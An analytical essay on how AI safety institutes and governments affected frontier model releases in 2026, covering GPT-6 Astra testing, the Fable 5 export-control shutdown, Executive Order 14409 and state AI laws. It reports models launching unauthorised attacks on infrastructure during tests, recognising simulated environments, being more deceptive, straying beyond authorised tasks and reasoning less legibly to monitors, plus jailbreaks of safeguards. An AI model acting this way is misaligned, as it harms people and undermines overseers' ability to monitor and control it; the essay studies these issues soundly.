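Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and UK AISI did not know how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

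OpenAI released Astra and, citing its own tests, described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning less likely to go beyond what its users wanted. In one test, Sol tried to break into nearby infrastructure in 56 per cent of runs instead of solving its assigned problem, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

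UK AISI published its fuller results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. It reported that Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the overall figure as 29.2 per cent of simulations. This is more than twice the 12 per cent in the system card, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs.

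Both organisations could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in one. But customers choosing Astra at launch read that it was better aligned, and the institute's contrary comparison appeared almost four weeks later.

The card's section on jailbreak testing describes work by OpenAI itself, the biosecurity group SecureBio and four private organisations. It describes no testing by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards every time it tested them. UK AISI may have tested Astra's safeguards without OpenAI mentioning it. The private testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but they may have been worse at finding jailbreaks than UK AISI.

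The card also gives some evidence that repairs lasted. OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, and none led to a working attack in its test. If these included UK AISI's jailbreaks from the summer, OpenAI had made sure its next model resisted them too. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. So advice that came too late to affect one release may have improved the next.

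### The December network test

On 1 December, almost three months after Astra's launch, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its most difficult simulated network. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 in model usage for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

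The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake affected the exercise. Still, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence of rapid progress since April, when Mythos first completed the institute's much weaker network.

The delay may have happened only because the Zero Energy network was not ready when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the institute's chief executive, de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time. Institutes will probably continue to face such delays, because a test hard enough for the newest model can take longer to build than the company takes to produce the next one.

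The timing was better for GPT-6.2 Astra, which UK AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, before its release later that month. OpenAI rated that model "Critical" at launch, and UK AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. OpenAI had reached this conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, at least, three months before the institute published. An outside check on a company's rating is useful to customers and governments, but in this case it gave OpenAI little reason to change its plans.

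### Releases that companies held back

Companies do sometimes delay or restrict a model. The guarded view allows for this, provided that the company's own judgement was the reason.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It had announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its security experts then supervised Astra as the model looked for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and Astra built working attacks on both.

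An accident also contributed. During one of OpenAI's security tests, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the source for these details, credits the company's own evaluations and the accident and mentions no institute.

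OpenAI then shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

Jain points to the company's own tests. But UK AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI knew about that finding by early September. The finding may have led OpenAI to look harder for the same behaviour in its next model. If so, UK AISI influenced a release, but so far this is only a guess.

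It is harder to tell whether advice influenced Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview to a small group instead of the public. UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average, Mythos finished 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the institute published these results six days after Anthropic announced the model. This timing suggests that Anthropic made its own decision, although the testers could have shared their results with the company privately beforehand.

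Within weeks, UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to everyone. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, drew attention to the contrast between the institute's nearly identical findings on the two models and the companies' opposite decisions.

The companies may have differed in how much they trusted their safeguards or how much they valued helping defenders. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have been unnecessarily cautious, and also mentioned critics who thought the company lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Under any of these explanations, something other than measured capability determined who got the model.

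### Late and missing access

An institute can affect a launch only if it gets the model in time. UK AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Two months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given it early access to their newest models, despite the promises companies had made at Bletchley Park. In May, the institute reported that it had tested one advanced model before release.

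Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. But companies could still decide what to share and when, and Google's behaviour caused a public argument in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a detailed account of its safety tests. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments. The letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, also complained that the company had not made clear whether government institutes had taken part in the testing. Google replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI.

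That reply did not fully answer the complaint, because testing after a release can't delay the launch. It can still lead to better safeguards, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent did. Outsiders also can't judge whether a company took advice seriously if they don't know when the company received it.

Even early access can last only a few days. UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy lasted four days, and a typical successful run took more than 15 hours. Apollo Research, a private testing group, had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. It found little deception but warned that this was weak evidence, because it had limited time and the model often recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI's access also depends on politics, as the 17-day hold in September 2026 showed. A developer that gives testers a few days shortly before a launch will probably hear about some bugs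 it can fix, but it leaves itself little time to reconsider the launch.

### Restricted access as a response to findings

People who think more highly of the institutes reply that this argument treats a release as a yes-or-no decision. Companies can also release a model with some abilities restricted, or give customers different levels of access.

OpenAI limited who could get GPT-6 Astra's help with exploiting software flaws. Under the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4 per cent of requests to show that a flaw could be exploited. It completed 92 per cent for security professionals in Daybreak Blue, a vetted programme that OpenAI planned to expand in stages. Ordinary customers therefore got a much less dangerous product than the one UK AISI tested with safeguards off. A restriction like this belongs with altered release decisions on the ladder of influence.

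OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions while it worked for customers, using a system that could pause or end a task that seemed unauthorised. The company said that this monitoring used a significant amount of computing power and would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It had already introduced cyber safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and it admitted that honest users would find them inconvenient. Companies therefore sometimes make repairs that use substantial resources or inconvenience their customers.

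It is less clear that the institutes caused these changes. OpenAI attributed Astra's monitoring to its experience using the model internally, and its other precautions to its own tests and the Hugging Face accident. UK AISI had warned about the kind of unauthorised behaviour that the monitoring is meant to catch, but OpenAI did not cite that warning as a reason. The monitoring also addresses the warning only imperfectly, since OpenAI acknowledged that the system could miss misbehaviour or step in too late.

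Another reply is that the institutes never claimed to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The British government ruled out that role for its own institute in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that UK AISI found jailbreaks and expected more to be found. It doesn't mention a recommendation to postpone the launch, so the institute may not have made one for OpenAI to reject.

This defence of the institutes is fair, but anyone who makes it grants much of the guarded view. If an institute reports a weakness without saying what should be done about it, the company decides how much the weakness matters. Ministers have been more direct. Narayan, for example, asked developers not to release systems they could not adequately control. But this appeal was general, so OpenAI could not learn from it whether a safeguard that experts could break within hours counted as adequate control.

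A commitment in the Astra system card may provide a better test. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. UK AISI's evaluations suggested that Astra could also do tasks roughly ten times as long without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, but wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. If a future model crosses that limit, OpenAI will have to decide whether to delay the release or break its commitment, using evidence that an institute helped to collect.

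## The view that advice counts only when the state can compel

OpenAI has promised to keep the monitoring of its future models above a certain limit, but no law requires it to do so. Sceptics of voluntary advice see this as the arrangement's main weakness. They think a company acts on an institute's findings when doing so takes little effort or when refusing might bring a government order, and otherwise does what it had already planned.

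This view was hard to test before 2026, because the US government had never explicitly limited the release of an advanced AI model. In June 2026 it used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, without issuing an order, it asked OpenAI to restrict a launch.

### The shadow of hierarchy

The state's power to settle a matter by law or executive decision influences people who are still negotiating, before anyone has used that power. Political scientists call this influence the "shadow of hierarchy".

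The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea in the early 1990s. In *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994), he argued that markets, communities and direct commands could not explain all the coordination in the modern world. He looked at people who negotiate as equals inside a larger structure, such as a hierarchical organisation, that affects the deals they reach.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, applied the idea to industries that regulate themselves. Legislators can threaten a company with an unwelcome law unless it changes its behaviour. The company's response depends on how likely they are to pass the law and how severe it would be. The threat of a severe law that nobody expects to pass may therefore have less effect than the threat of a mild one that seems certain to pass.

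One example that supporters of this view give is the European paper and PVC industries, which Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. The threat of legislation made these industries willing to regulate themselves. They still needed at least a weak threat before they would carry out what they had agreed, and monitoring by campaign groups was not a sufficient substitute.

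Threats don't always work, though. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a study of technical standards for freight transport, describes a credible threat of legislation that backfired. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also suggest that a government has less control over a technically complicated field. In AI, officials may have the power to give an order without knowing which order would help, and an institute's technical judgement could supply that knowledge.

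### Fable 5: from testing to shutdown

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, then built Fable 5 as a safer model for general use. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted organisations.

In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic also told the government several times when it planned to release the model, and the government did not object.

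Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

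Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and provided no details of the threat. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and left the models running.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a government licence before it could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off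 for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), but the talks stalled the next day. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the day after.

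Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order on the same subject within a few hours, which is the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics. But it also shows that the possibility of an order isn't always enough to make a company comply. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials said they had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after it gave a foreign company access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off that access without any such threat. If Anthropic did know an order was possible, it presumably thought the government was unlikely to act so drastically over a minor bypass.

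### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick said in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also thought that Anthropic had been careless. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported that White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

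One official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government needed to strengthen its own systems before the model became available again, perhaps within a few weeks. That reason had little to do with Anthropic's safeguards.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* offers a better argument for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. If attackers could easily get around Fable's safeguards, they might gain much the same dangerous abilities.

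Anthropic mainly objected that the Amazon researchers had not come close to those abilities. It tested the bypass against other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from using this bypass on Fable.

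Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending their own software. In her view, a useful model has to answer them.

Anthropic also objected to the process. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a transparent, fair procedure based on technical facts.

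Anthropic has the better technical argument on the published evidence, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Officials had to decide within about a day, and they may have worried that one bypass would lead to a worse one. But they could have asked the government's own testers, who had been attacking the same safeguards for weeks.

In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the export controls as further punishment. A White House official told Axios that the two matters were unrelated. If companies suspect they were connected, they may respond to the threat of an order by staying friendly with officials instead of listening to testers.

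### What the order achieved and what CAISI contributed

While its models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier stopped that specific technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The repair made Fable less useful for honest customers because the new classifier interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic accepted this even though it considered the original bypass harmless. An order can evidently get a company to make a repair it thinks unnecessary, whether or not the repair makes anyone safer.

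Anthropic also promised the government more than it had before. For its most advanced models, it would give official testers expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It would also provide computing power for government research and notify officials about significant jailbreaks. These promises could help CAISI in later tests, though Anthropic made them to "designated government partners", which may also include intelligence agencies.

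CAISI itself checked the safeguards. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the new classifier comes close to a verified fix on the ladder of influence. CAISI may also have given Lutnick a technical reason to lift the controls, since he said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

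But other things could have persuaded him. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances led to the decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick's letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. All three concern the company's future conduct. The government may also have finished the most urgent work on its own systems by then.

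CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government because it suggests the order went against the judgement of the government's own testers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models.

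It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI had examined Amazon's bypass before 12 June, or had advised anyone to restrict the model. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the ultimatum. Most likely, the order forced Anthropic to act on a private company's finding, and CAISI's testing then helped the government decide whether it could safely withdraw the order.

### The request to OpenAI

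OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. In late June the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the government's first request to restrict an American model before launch.

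A source told Axios that the White House had intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed without receiving an export-control letter. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped to launch more widely a couple of weeks later. The company gave GPT-5.6 to the approved partners on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July.

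The shadow of hierarchy predicts this pattern. Officials had carried out a threat against Anthropic two weeks before, so OpenAI had good reason to believe they might do it again. OpenAI changed its release plans at their request, which companies have rarely done in response to an institute's findings. The delay also gave testers more time to attack the safeguards before everyone could use the model.

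OpenAI may have cooperated for other reasons. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also knew the delay would probably be short, and a two-week preview for large customers is a much smaller burden than an indefinite shutdown.

However, the two cases don't show officials enforcing the advice of AI safety institutes. UK AISI and other testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 when Commerce restricted it. The institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, yet officials only delayed that model briefly. Officials were therefore harsher on the model that had done better in the institute's tests. Those results don't prove that Fable was safer, because the testers may have had different amounts of time and access.

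### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump withdrew that draft after Sacks asked him to reconsider, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

The final text, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

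The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences early.

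The 30 days therefore come before the limited release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. This could give testers more time than they have usually had. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

The order does not name CAISI or guarantee it a role. It calls for the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department about a particular model. The Center for AI Safety reported that this happened because officials wanted traditional security agencies to take charge. CAISI can still influence decisions, as its work on Fable 5 suggests.

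The law firm Ropes & Gray called the choice of an intelligence agency significant. Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets it, and the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or 30 days could be too short to find a serious risk.

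The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework and completed it that month, largely out of public view. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators complained that same month of a "black-box" process and unanswered questions about how the framework would work.

### Whether the framework is voluntary

The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would harm free speech and innovation.

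Critics reply that this hardly matters when the government can punish a company in another way. The export-control power comes from a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the executive order leaves such powers intact. Commerce can use it by sending a private letter to a single company. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that an ordinary licence requires.

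He also explained how this power might support the voluntary framework. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This is close to the textbook definition of the shadow of hierarchy, since a developer can lawfully refuse to share its model under the framework but then risks a letter like Anthropic's.

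Anthropic also still faces the threat. The letter that lifted the controls reserved the right to restore them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the company was preparing to go public, and investors would not welcome the risk of another sudden shutdown.

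The administration may also be using its influence to decide who gets early access. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government to approve the partners who receive their most capable cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts the report and connects it to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

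The denial is probably legally correct, since no rule requires a developer to obtain approval, but incomplete about what happens in practice. One official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and the two companies that built such models that month both ended up releasing them in stages that officials had agreed to. A company that ignored the framework would be taking a considerable risk.

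The size of that risk depends partly on whether the export controls would survive in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export rules traditionally cover goods or information that move between countries, whereas here only access crosses the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also argues that the government's theory fits this kind of access badly.

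Using the power is also politically difficult. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the Anthropic order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Even Sacks, who had defended that order, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The senators who wrote in August feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American models could disappear without warning, or if nervous developers made American models refuse too much legitimate security work.

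If companies conclude that the government would lose in court or would not want another public fight, the threat will influence them less. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler described the Anthropic controls as a step towards objective standards across the government. Published standards would help companies predict when refusing advice might lead to an order.

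### Repairs made without a threat

The strict view that advice counts only when the state can compel companies to follow it does not fit the repairs of 2025, such as OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards. Lutnick had said there was no plan to regulate AI, and no one had threatened either company with export controls over its safeguards.

Companies may cooperate partly to make legislation seem unnecessary. But if any law a government might pass one day counts as a threat, then a threat always exists and no evidence could contradict the view. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's version is more useful because it links a company's response to how likely the threat is. In the United States in 2025, legislation was unlikely, but companies still made the repairs.

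Stronger threats don't reliably lead to better repairs either. Anthropic's voluntary redesign was much more thorough than the classifier it built under the export controls. That classifier mainly blocked one technique that the company considered harmless. Engineers probably do better work when a finding convinces them that a problem is real.

Compulsion seems to matter more for when a model is released and who gets access. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only under an order, and OpenAI postponed the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the request of officials who had just issued such an order. Companies have also delayed models because of their own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But the public record contains no equally clear case of a company postponing a launch because of a problem reported by an institute that was not backed by the power to compel.

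The 17-day hold on UK AISI's access in September 2026 fits this pattern. American developers had voluntarily shared models with the institute for years, but they delayed its access at the request of the government that could restrict their products.

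## The view that advice matters most through laws, standards and public warnings

An institute that can't persuade a company to postpone a launch may still influence the rules for later launches. People who take this view consider legislators, ministers and network operators more important readers of an institute's work than the company whose model it tested. Legislators can write a guideline into law, and ministers and network operators can prepare for a dangerous model whatever its developer decides.

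A private bug report improves one product from a company that agreed to testing, while a law also covers companies that never agree to it and stays in force when managers change their minds. Legislators also need technical advice more than developers do. OpenAI can test its own models for hacking ability, but a state senator can't, and may not want to rely on OpenAI's account.

This kind of influence is easy to overstate because public documents are cited so often. Politicians may cite experts because they learned something from them or because they want support for a decision they have already made, so a citation proves only that somebody knew of the document. Better evidence would be a clause that legislators took from the document, or a decision that changed after it appeared.

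### NIST's voluntary framework in state law

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before Britain opened the first AI safety institute. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. It shows how a legislature can give legal force to non-binding advice, although CAISI did not write the framework and it contains no test results.

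Colorado went furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies using such systems to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" several things, including the company's size and the guidance in the "latest version" of NIST's framework. A company could instead use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework that was at least as strict. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a programme consistent with NIST's framework was a way to demonstrate "reasonable care".

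The framework was also part of a legal defence. If the state's attorney general sued, a company could have escaped liability by proving that it had found and corrected the violation itself, for example through red-teaming as NIST defines the term. It would also have had to prove that it otherwise complied with both NIST's voluntary framework and the ISO standard, or with an accepted alternative.

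The words "latest version" let NIST change what Colorado companies had to consider without a vote in Colorado. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A state law against discrimination would then have referred companies to a document that federal officials had edited with the opposite priorities.

This approach was never tested in Colorado, because the legislature postponed the act and then replaced it before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, and to offer a human review if the decision goes against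 them. But it drops the duty of reasonable care and the risk management programme, which were the reason for citing the framework. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, objected that legislators had removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act should take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the federal Justice Department had intervened in xAI's case against the original act.

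So NIST's advice reached the top rung of the ladder of influence, "rule or law altered", without ever binding a company. A working group set up in October 2025 by Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the 2024 act with reservations, did much better. It published a proposal the following March, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The bill went from introduction to signature in two weeks, passing 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The legislature had no duty to follow this group either, but the governor had asked for its advice, and legislators had already failed to amend the act themselves.

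Texas makes less use of NIST's work, but its law is in force. The governor signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Among other things, it bans AI systems designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review. The company must also "substantially" comply with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework.

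This probably gives few companies a strong reason to adopt NIST's profile. The same section also protects a company that discovers a violation through red-teaming, through a complaint or by following a state agency's guidelines, and none of these depends on NIST. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Many of the bans apply only to companies that intended the harm, so a company that makes an honest mistake may not need the defence.

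### California's expert report

California is a better-documented case of advice that preceded a law, although the advisers did not come from an AI safety institute. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before training, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down a dangerous model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

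SB 1047 would have given the US AI Safety Institute's guidance some legal weight by requiring developers to consider it. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out expensive models without regard to how people used them. His veto message said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and it cited the guidance on national security risks that the institute was developing as an example of evidence-based work.

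Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Their group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The following month Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

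Official documents link the law to the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that the law "builds on recommendations" from the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, compares the law and the report in more detail.

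| What the experts advised or discussed | What the legislature did |
|---|---|
| Developers should be open about risks and how they reduce them | Required large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and let the public report one too |
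| Concentrate on risks that go beyond those of earlier technology | Excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere |
| Make it possible to update the definition of a covered model, including what it measures | Told the state's technology department to recommend changes each year, which the legislature may ignore |
| Independent evaluation of models | Dropped a plan for compulsory audits from 2030, and required large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments |

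The committee staff's summary first says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", but later says it "incorporates some of" them. The second description is more accurate. Legislators closely followed the advice on openness and incident reports, but were much less willing to make anyone check what companies disclosed. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers. The committee attributes these cuts to opponents' concerns.

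Some changes have more than one possible cause. The exclusion for publicly available information fits the experts' advice to concentrate on new risks, but the committee also lists it among the changes made to accommodate opponents. Other parts of SB 53 came from elsewhere. Wiener had already proposed whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster in SB 1047, and the committee names the EU's AI Act as another inspiration.

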